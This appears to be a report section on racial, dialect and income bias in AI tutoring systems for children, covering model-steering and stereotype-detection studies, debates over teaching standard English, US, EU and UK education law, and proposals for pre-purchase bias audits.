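| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
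| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering did not make the models use AAE everywhere. After a standard English beginning, the share of times they chose the standard ending changed by at most three percentage points. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by no more than 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

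However, the percentages in the table depend heavily on the set-up. Without steering, Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 42.9% of the time in this test but 63.4% in the study's main audit. Cutting the posts in a different place raised Phi-4's figure in that audit from 40.1% to 60.1%, again without steering. The comparison between methods is more reliable because every method was tested on the same choices.

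The researchers put more trust in a measure that compares the probabilities a model assigns to each ending, because it hardly changes with where they cut the posts. On that measure, steering reduced the preference for standard English by only 7% to 21%, and fine-tuning by 3% to 10%.

Three AAE speakers compared the models' steered and unsteered continuations of 200 text openings in AAE, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version closer to the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They also flagged the steered text as exaggerated less often (5.1% compared with 35.2%). All three were members of the research team, so an independent group should repeat the test.

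Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a school can't apply it to a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. The researchers did not test whether a steered model answers a child's AAE question more accurately or gives better feedback. Steering would best suit a tool that continues or edits a child's story. More AAE in a tutor's own explanations could be unwelcome, since many of the Black adults in Sandoval's survey preferred standard English in formal settings.

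### More varied training data

The fine-tuning results show that more examples of a dialect can help, at least a little. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which adding dialect to the training data could make models less accurate in standard English, so developers have to test models in both the dialect and standard English.

The evidence for speech recognition is more encouraging. Dong and colleagues' reading system made fewer mistakes after training on recordings of children, but it is unclear whether it improved as much for AAE speakers as for other children.

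Good data is slow and expensive to collect. Buddemeyer and colleagues recruited participants through a website that let each person choose only one ethnicity, which may have discouraged people with more than one from taking part. They also doubted that they could find enough people from narrower groups, such as Black women.

Having an LLM write the missing examples is cheaper but risky. UPchieve tried using models to translate tutoring transcripts into AAE and a Mexican American mix of Spanish and English. The results were often ordinary Spanish or an outdated, stereotyped version of AAE. Zhou and colleagues later got more realistic AAE by giving a model detailed grammar instructions, but a developer would still need AAE speakers to check the output.

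More African American English (AAE) in the training data would not stop a model from associating "low-income" with "struggling". Training a model to teach well does not reliably solve this either. Zhao and colleagues found that such training can reduce one bias and increase another.

### Asking the model to check itself

Before replying, an AI tutor could use a model to check the conversation for stereotypes. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (Arronte Alvarez and Fincham, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do this.

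The 1,727 conversations in the dataset are based on real ones between an AI tutor and people learning English at a Southeast Asian university. DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote each conversation and added one turn based on StereoSet, a standard collection of statements for testing bias. A student might say that girls are bad at mathematics (a stereotype), that girls are good at it (an anti-stereotype) or something neutral. Two experts removed conversations in which the added turn did not fit, which left 610 with a stereotype, 554 with an anti-stereotype and 563 with a neutral statement.

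The models had to say which of the three each dialogue contained and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. The researchers also tested them on the original StereoSet statements:

| Model | Accuracy on StereoSet | Accuracy on tutoring dialogues | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.7% | 54.3% | 89.4 | 89.9 |
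| GPT-5.1 | 51.4% | 49.7% | 96.7 | 93.8 |

The confidence figures are averages for the tutoring dialogues. The models were wrong on nearly half of the dialogues, though they did better than always answering "stereotype", which would have been right 35% of the time. When asked to reconsider, the models changed their answers in only 0.1% of cases.

The models' stated confidence was little help in finding their mistakes. When the researchers asked for a separate score for each of the three answers, average confidence in wrong answers fell, but it was still about 84. Only 4% of Claude's mistakes had a confidence score below 70. If a product sent a teacher only the answers that scored below 70, the teacher would not see the other 96% of mistakes.

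Accuracy over three categories somewhat understates how well the models would work as a filter for stereotypes. Claude often labeled anti-stereotypes as neutral, which wouldn't matter if the aim were only to catch stereotypes. Its detailed results show that it caught about 340 of the 610 stereotypes and wrongly flagged about 235 other dialogues. It was therefore right about 71% of the time on whether a dialogue contained a stereotype, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right 65% of the time.

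The researchers then took 100 of Claude's mistakes and had it explain its judgement and write feedback as the student's teacher. Two raters found that the tone of the feedback closely matched Claude's stated confidence in 68% of cases. A student would therefore often get a confident reply based on a mistaken judgement. The raters did not assess whether the feedback itself was biased.

These results have several limits. The dialogues were machine-written, and the added turns may sound less natural than what students say. The correct answers came from StereoSet's labels, and some statements may be open to interpretation. The researchers did not report how accurately people could sort the same dialogues, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the models. The original learners were university students, not children.

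Even a perfect stereotype detector would miss much of the bias that matched audits find, because a reply such as "Great effort! The answer is 7/12" contains no stereotype. To check for this bias, a product would have to generate replies with and without the label and compare them, but it would be simpler to use the reply without the label.

An AI model can also misread evidence of bias. In another test, UPchieve found that models' continuations of prompts about African Americans scored slightly more positive than their continuations of prompts about European Americans. When UPchieve asked models to interpret the scores as if for an academic paper, they reported a bias against African Americans, even after it challenged them to criticise their interpretation. Without the academic context, they interpreted the scores correctly.

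### Letting the model write less

Developers can have people write most of the tutor's language instead of checking everything a model writes. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks children about their plans for a robot. The researchers wrote the main questions. After each open answer, an LLM decides whether the child has given enough detail and writes a follow-up question only if not. When one child planned to make a robot walk and talk "by coding", the LLM asked for more detail.

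Nine middle-school children tried the system at a summer camp. The follow-up questions helped some of them say more about their goals, but repetitive or poorly matched questions put children off.

The design by Sharma and colleagues would give every child the same main questions, whatever a profile said about them. The researchers did not create it to reduce bias or test whether it does. Bias could still enter when the LLM decides whether an answer is good enough. If it judged answers in African American English (AAE) too vague more often than the same answers in standard English, AAE speakers would have to explain themselves more. An audit could check this by giving the LLM the same answers in both dialects.

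### Teacher review

A teacher can catch an obviously inappropriate comment, and few would let "girls like us" through in feedback on a girl's essay. A teacher who knows the child can also see when an explanation is too easy or when the AI has misunderstood a sentence in dialect.

Patterns are much harder to see because a teacher usually reads one student's feedback at a time and never sees the feedback the same essay would have received under another label.

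Reading a whole class's feedback doesn't solve this. With only 20 or so replies to each group, even a gap of 15 percentage points in how often the tutor gives away the answer could easily be due to chance. The students' work also differs, so a teacher couldn't tell whether a gap came from the tutor or from the work.

Finding such patterns requires pooling the output from many classes or running a matched audit. A school could also count how often the tutor gives away answers to each group, but it would need to compare students who made similar mistakes.

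At three minutes per student, a teacher also needs an hour and a half to check feedback for a class of 30. A chatbot replies within seconds, so a teacher can usually read its conversations only afterwards. Teachers may also share the model's bias. Those in Harber's experiment showed a similar imbalance of praise and criticism, so some might approve of it in an AI's feedback.

### Lessons on language and identity

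Buddemeyer and colleagues suggested teaching children to recognise how language signals identity and to reshape technology to suit their communities. Such lessons might help a child question what a model writes, but they don't remove the model's bias.

*Agentic Engagement with a Programmable Dialog System* (Buddemeyer, Hatley and colleagues) describes a robot character for these lessons. Middle-school-aged children can change its vocabulary, the messages it recognises and how it responds. They program it with visual blocks or by talking to it. The researchers were concerned that people usually adapt their language to a chatbot, much as they would for a small child, and so learn to fit the technology instead of changing it.

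In one exercise, children discuss how greetings relate to identity, design their own greeting and program the robot to use it. They then imagine what else the robot would need to do to greet people the way they want. A child might notice that the robot recognises "Good morning" but not "What's good?", and add the second greeting. This would show her that someone chose which greetings the robot understands.

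The 2021 description presented a plan but no results. The project's web page, FACET Lab's *A Culturally-Responsible Social Programmable Robot*, describes a curriculum that combines coding with discussions of power and identity. The team and its collaborators have since published several small studies. *Unwritten Magic* (Buddemeyer, Nwogu and colleagues, 2022) reports first impressions from 12 middle-school learners of colour who helped design AI dialogue.

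*I Want to Be Unique From Other Robots* (Li, Nwogu and colleagues, 2023) describes online design sessions with 15 girls aged 12 to 14. In one session, the girls told an imagined robot how to speak to them, for instance when they had something to celebrate. In a later session, one girl said that a robot for nine-year-olds shouldn't use big words. The girls generally wanted to decide the robot's purpose, but many would let it choose its own name or personality. None of the participants was listed as Black, so the study provides little evidence about how AAE speakers would change a robot's language.

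*I am a Technology Creator* (Li, Solyst and colleagues, 2025) followed seven Black girls aged 9 to 12 through a 20-hour robotics camp. On the first day, one girl, Jada, said she was not a technology creator because she wasn't an expert. On the last day, she said she was, "because I created a robot". This change in how she saw herself is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that she would notice a biased reply from an AI tutor.

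A direct test would randomly assign some classes to the lessons and others to an ordinary coding course. Afterwards, every pupil would use a tutor that sometimes gave away the answer or changed their dialect without comment. The researchers could count how often pupils asked for a hint instead, or told the tutor to leave their words alone.

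## What do equality, diversity and inclusion require of tutoring AI?

Equality concerns how a tutor treats children, diversity concerns whose language and lives appear in what it says, and inclusion concerns who decides what it does. A tutor can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A tutor that gives every child the same stories, all about one group, treats children equally but isn't diverse. If a company consults parents and they ask for a tutor that uses only standard English, including them in the decision makes the tutor's language less diverse.

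### Two meanings of equality

Equality can mean giving the same feedback for the same work, which a matched audit tests. It can also mean giving each child the support they need to reach the same goal, which American educators usually call equity.

Suppose Ana and Ben hand in identical paragraphs that make a claim without evidence. Ana arrived from Guatemala last year, and Ben has always spoken English. Under the first meaning, both get the same comment. Under the second, Ana's comment might also explain the word "evidence" in Spanish.

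A tutor can satisfy both meanings here if it asks both children for evidence and gives Ana extra help with the word. Extra help becomes a problem when it replaces demanding work, as when models told that a writer was an English language learner (ELL) commented more on spelling and less on argument. A teacher who spends ten extra minutes with Ana also has less time for Ben. Software removes this source of conflict because it can explain a word to Ana without taking time from him.

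People still disagree about which outcomes a tutor should aim for. If a tutor raises every child's score by the same amount, the gap between rich and poor pupils stays the same. That satisfies people who want equal treatment, but people who want schools to narrow gaps may think the tutor should do more for children who are behind. An audit can't settle this, because people disagree about what schools are for.

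### The case for looking beyond bias

Researchers usually look for bias by comparing what different groups receive, such as scores. In *Equity Beyond Bias in Language Technologies for Education*, Mayfield, Madaio and colleagues (2019) argued that this work is vital but not enough, because it can miss representational harm. For example, some learners may never see people like themselves in a tool's texts.

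Their argument draws on an older tradition in education. The Brazilian philosopher Paulo Freire objected to "banking", in which teachers deposit the dominant culture's views in pupils. Later educators criticised the "deficit model", which treats a child's home culture as a lack of knowledge about the majority culture. The alternative is to build on "funds of knowledge", the skills and information that children pick up at home and in their communities. A girl who helps at her family's market stall may already work out discounts in her head, so a tutor could start a lesson on percentages with those discounts.

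Reading software often asks factual questions about a text, but Mayfield and colleagues cite research in which struggling readers understood more when they asked the questions themselves and the teacher listened. A program that asked only factual questions could therefore serve those readers badly. Essay-scoring software has a similar problem if its scoring guide rewards only the style of the dominant school culture.

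Mayfield and colleagues also want developers to come from the same background as the children they build for. They warn that outsiders who create a character from a marginalised group risk "digital Blackface". They also want researchers to accept that some problems don't need software.

The paper is a review and a research agenda, so it does not test whether tools built this way teach better. Some of its support is also weak, such as its claim that bilingualism markedly improves cognitive function, which psychologists dispute.

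Current products also have difficulty building on what a child knows, because this requires knowing the child. A model that has only a label for the child may rely on a stereotype instead. When models answered a "Hispanic" student in Spanish although the prompt was in English, this was arguably an attempt at cultural relevance. A tutor could avoid this by asking the student what she does at weekends.

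Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue that comparing a system's performance across groups is inadequate when the inequality lies in the structure of schooling. That may be right, but a district choosing between two AI tutors still needs that comparison to find out which one gives poor children worse explanations.

### Is teaching standard English a help or a slight?

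The first argument for teaching standard English is that it gives children opportunities, because tests, universities and many employers expect it. Some children learn it at home, and the rest depend largely on school. If a girl writes "I be working hard" in a job application and her tutor only praises her enthusiasm, she may learn the rule only after an employer rejects her. On this view, saying nothing about dialect is another way of withholding feedback, and it most harms the children who have the fewest other ways to learn. Some of the Black parents and teachers whom Cassell described felt strongly about this.

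Standard English is a social norm, so a tutor that marks "She happy" as simply wrong teaches something false about language. Mayfield and colleagues use the term "linguistic imperialism" for the privileged position of dominant languages, such as English over regional languages in India, and see the same effect in the treatment of African American English (AAE). They note that language-learning software typically neither teaches people to switch between varieties nor accepts such switching as input.

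The deeper complaint is that children have to change how they speak because of other people's prejudice, such as that of an employer who thinks less of an applicant who says "She happy". Schools that teach children to prefer one variety of English may also help to sustain that prejudice. And a child who masters standard grammar may still face discrimination because of her name or accent.

Supporters of correcting how children speak can reply that a child looking for a job can't wait for employers to change. Critics can answer that children may stop listening to a tutor that insults how their families speak, though no experiment has isolated how such correction affects learning.

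Both sides could largely accept a tutor that teaches standard English in addition to the variety a child already uses. Mayfield and colleagues favour helping learners to choose when to use each variety. For the job application, the tutor could write, "Most employers expect standard English, so you could write 'I work hard' here." It would leave the child's original sentence alone in a story's dialogue. In a science answer, it would respond only to the science. The rule depends on the task, so the tutor doesn't need to guess the child's race.

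Critics could still fairly object that the school has assigned one variety to job applications and the other to dialogue. This raises the question of who should make such decisions.

### What companies and teachers worry about

For *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed people at six education technology providers and 23 educators, mostly in the United States, between November 2023 and February 2024. Each provider's product had at least 10,000 active student users. The researchers first asked open questions about harm, then about specific harms that nobody had mentioned.

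| Harm | Who raised it unprompted | What providers did | What educators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or biased content, privacy violations, false statements | Both | Human oversight, software filters, limits on use | Checked output, taught students to question it, limited use |
| Cheating | Both | Software restrictions | Talked to students, changed assignments, used detectors |
| Less learning | Both | Measured how helpful the tool was | Had students critique output, limited use |
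| Weaker social development | Educators | Nothing reported | Limited use |
| Less autonomy for teachers | Educators | Nothing reported | Taught themselves about AI |
| More work for teachers | Educators | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Greater inequality between schools | Educators | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

The educators mostly saw inequality as a matter of money. One educator feared that well-off districts would buy these tools and that struggling districts, whose pupils were already behind, would not. Neither group had a remedy for this inequality.

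Providers treated biased content, such as subtle stereotyping, as a different problem from toxic content, and were less sure what to do about it. Two reported telling the model to avoid biased responses. One collected student data to check whether its tool helped all demographic groups equally, but two others limited their access to student data because they feared seeming "creepy". Limiting access protects privacy but makes it harder to check for bias.

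Several educators had seen bias, including "Eurocentric" output and negative stereotypes about Black children. Many felt able to deal with it, often by discussing it with the class. This approach works only for bias visible in a single reply, so they were probably too confident.

Harvey and colleagues recommend that schools involve teachers in buying decisions and don't penalise those who choose not to use a tool. But their sample was small, and 14 of the 23 educators already had a positive opinion of LLMs. The study also includes no children or parents, and inclusion would require asking them too.

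### The law in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars schools that take federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Other federal laws cover sex and disability. None of these laws covers family income, the label that models have responded to most consistently.

The federal education department also had rules against "disparate impact", meaning unintended harm to one group from a neutral policy, until it removed them on 24 July 2026. If a policy harmed one racial group more than others, the institution had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). The rules could have applied to a reading test that marked AAE speakers wrong more often. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, only the government could enforce them, so parents could not sue under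 them.

The same dispute about equality arose when the U.S. Department of Education dropped its old discrimination rules. The department argued that the rules let demographic data alone establish a violation and pushed schools towards "racial balancing". In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) report that Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under two Democratic presidents, said enforcement could suffer because intentional discrimination is harder to prove. Ray Li, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, said the rules had made districts check their policies even when the government wasn't enforcing them.

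The change matters a great deal for AI, because an AI tutor can treat children differently without anyone at the school intending or noticing it. But the department has a point about data, because a gap in results doesn't by itself show what caused it.

Nixon Peabody notes that schools still may not discriminate intentionally, and that states including California, New York and Illinois may still prohibit unintended discriminatory effects. The firm also expected a court challenge, partly because the department had not invited public comment first.

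#### Federal guidance on AI

In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the department has since rescinded. It described a three-step test for different treatment:

1. Did the school treat a student differently from a similar student of another race, colour or national origin?
2. If so, can it give a legitimate reason?
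3. Is that the real reason?

A matched audit could help answer the first question. A school would struggle with the second if it knowingly sent pupils' race to a tutor and the tutor then wrote those pupils weaker feedback. A school that didn't know its software used race would probably have a better defence.

In one example in the guidance, a school relies almost entirely on a computer program to teach English to English language learners (ELLs), while a teacher works directly with other pupils. After two years, the ELLs have not improved. The office said it would probably have reason to investigate. Even if the program's wording were fair, the arrangement would be unequal because only the other pupils work directly with a teacher.

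The Legal Defense Fund points out that rescinding guidance doesn't repeal the laws behind it. But schools have lost an official explanation of how those laws apply to AI.

The U.S. Department of Education now encourages AI through its grants. Its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) responds to a comment asking it to require rigorous bias testing. The department declined, saying that existing law and guidance covered many of the concerns, but it added "and ethical" to its description of the AI use it wants to fund. The priority steers grants, and Bailey (2026) notes in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that it is not a regulation or mandate.

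#### Oklahoma

State laws go further in some respects. The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), in effect since 1 July 2026, bars schools from using AI as the primary basis for grades, discipline or placement. Districts must tell parents every year which AI tools they use and why, and parents can opt their children out of tools that students use directly. Each district must adopt an AI policy before the 2027–28 school year.

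The Act also requires an educator to review AI output before anyone uses it in teaching or feedback. A literal reading of this requirement would rule out live chatbots, because no teacher can approve each reply before the child sees it. But the Act defines and regulates tools that give students AI-generated feedback, so legislators presumably did not mean to ban them. Schools will need the state to explain what counts as review.

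The Act does not mention bias. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reports that the state's next guidance will cover how to identify it. The opt-out gives parents some say over whether their child uses a tool, but none over its language toward the children who keep using it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is used to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes counts even when the results are used to steer a pupil's learning, so a tutor that scores answers and picks the next lesson is probably high-risk. A chatbot that only explains fractions on request may not be.

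Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Schools should check the current timetable before relying on either date. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most AI that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices.

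In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 still prohibits the kind of unintended discrimination that the US department has stopped pursuing. Its rule on indirect discrimination bars schools from practices that put pupils who share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A school could break this rule unintentionally by using a reading tutor that keeps misjudging children of one ethnic group. State schools must also consider equality when they make decisions, including when they choose software. Family income is not a protected characteristic, and neither is a regional dialect unless it is tied to ethnic or national origin.

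England's Department for Education also has product safety standards for generative AI, which it first published as "expectations" in January 2025. They deal mainly with matters such as harmful content, monitoring, privacy and security. They call for testing with a diverse and realistic range of users, but don't limit how much results can differ between groups.

### Certificates and a test before purchase

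Companies can also seek voluntary certification. The American non-profit Digital Promise has offered a certificate for products that prioritise racial equity in their AI design, based on evidence that the company submits. Certification can reward careful developers, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply. Evidence of a good design process also doesn't show that the product's replies are fair.

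*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which no AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children could win a school district contract until it passed a bias test. The test would become part of the privacy check that most districts already run before buying a product. An evaluator would run a matched audit, giving the tool student work that varies in the student's name and in the background and speech patterns the writing suggests. The evaluator would also review which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it tells in full, because an audit can miss these problems. A tool that failed either the audit or the review would lose its eligibility.

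#### Cost and pass marks

A reliable test needs a lot of replies. Suppose a tutor gives the answer away in about 30% of them, and a district wants to be confident that the rate differs by less than five percentage points between two groups. The margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ replies per group)

With 200 replies per group, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so even a tutor with a measured gap of zero couldn't pass. With 2,000 replies per group, the margin is about three points, but testing ten groups would take 20,000 replies for this one behaviour.

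Software can generate and score the replies cheaply, but people have to check the scoring. A small district would struggle to do that checking for every product. A state could test each product once and share the results, similar to the centralised, independent reviews that Harvey and colleagues recommend.

A good pass rule for tutoring AI would set the largest acceptable gap between groups of children and require enough data to show that the real gap is smaller. This would be better than requiring "no statistically significant gap", because small tests rarely find one, while an unbiased tutor has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent comparisons at the usual threshold. Someone would still have to choose the limit. A gap of five percentage points might be tolerable in how often a tutor uses a child's name, but not in how often it refuses to help.

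#### Gaming

A company that knew the test essays could tune its product to them, so evaluators would need to keep the essays secret and replace them regularly. A company could also close a gap between groups by making the tutor worse for everyone. For example, a tutor that gives every child the finished answer treats all groups alike, so the test would also need a minimum standard of teaching.

Products can also change after they pass a test. One provider told Harvey and colleagues that it had to keep retesting its prompts and safeguards because OpenAI kept updating the model it used. A product that passes in September might fail in January, so it should be tested again whenever its model changes.

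#### Which groups?

Knox wants the test to focus on students whom digital tools have harmed before. This is a sensible start, but it favours groups that researchers have already studied. A test based only on legally protected groups would leave out income. Covering combinations of characteristics quickly increases the number of replies needed. Five racial groups, two genders, three income levels and two home languages make 60 profiles, or 120,000 replies at 2,000 per profile.

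Knox argues that a tool that is safe for the children most at risk is safe for every child. This is often true, but some changes that help with one dialect can make a model less accurate in another, so evaluators should test tools with every group they can.

A purchase test also reaches only the products that districts buy, and not general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for schoolwork.
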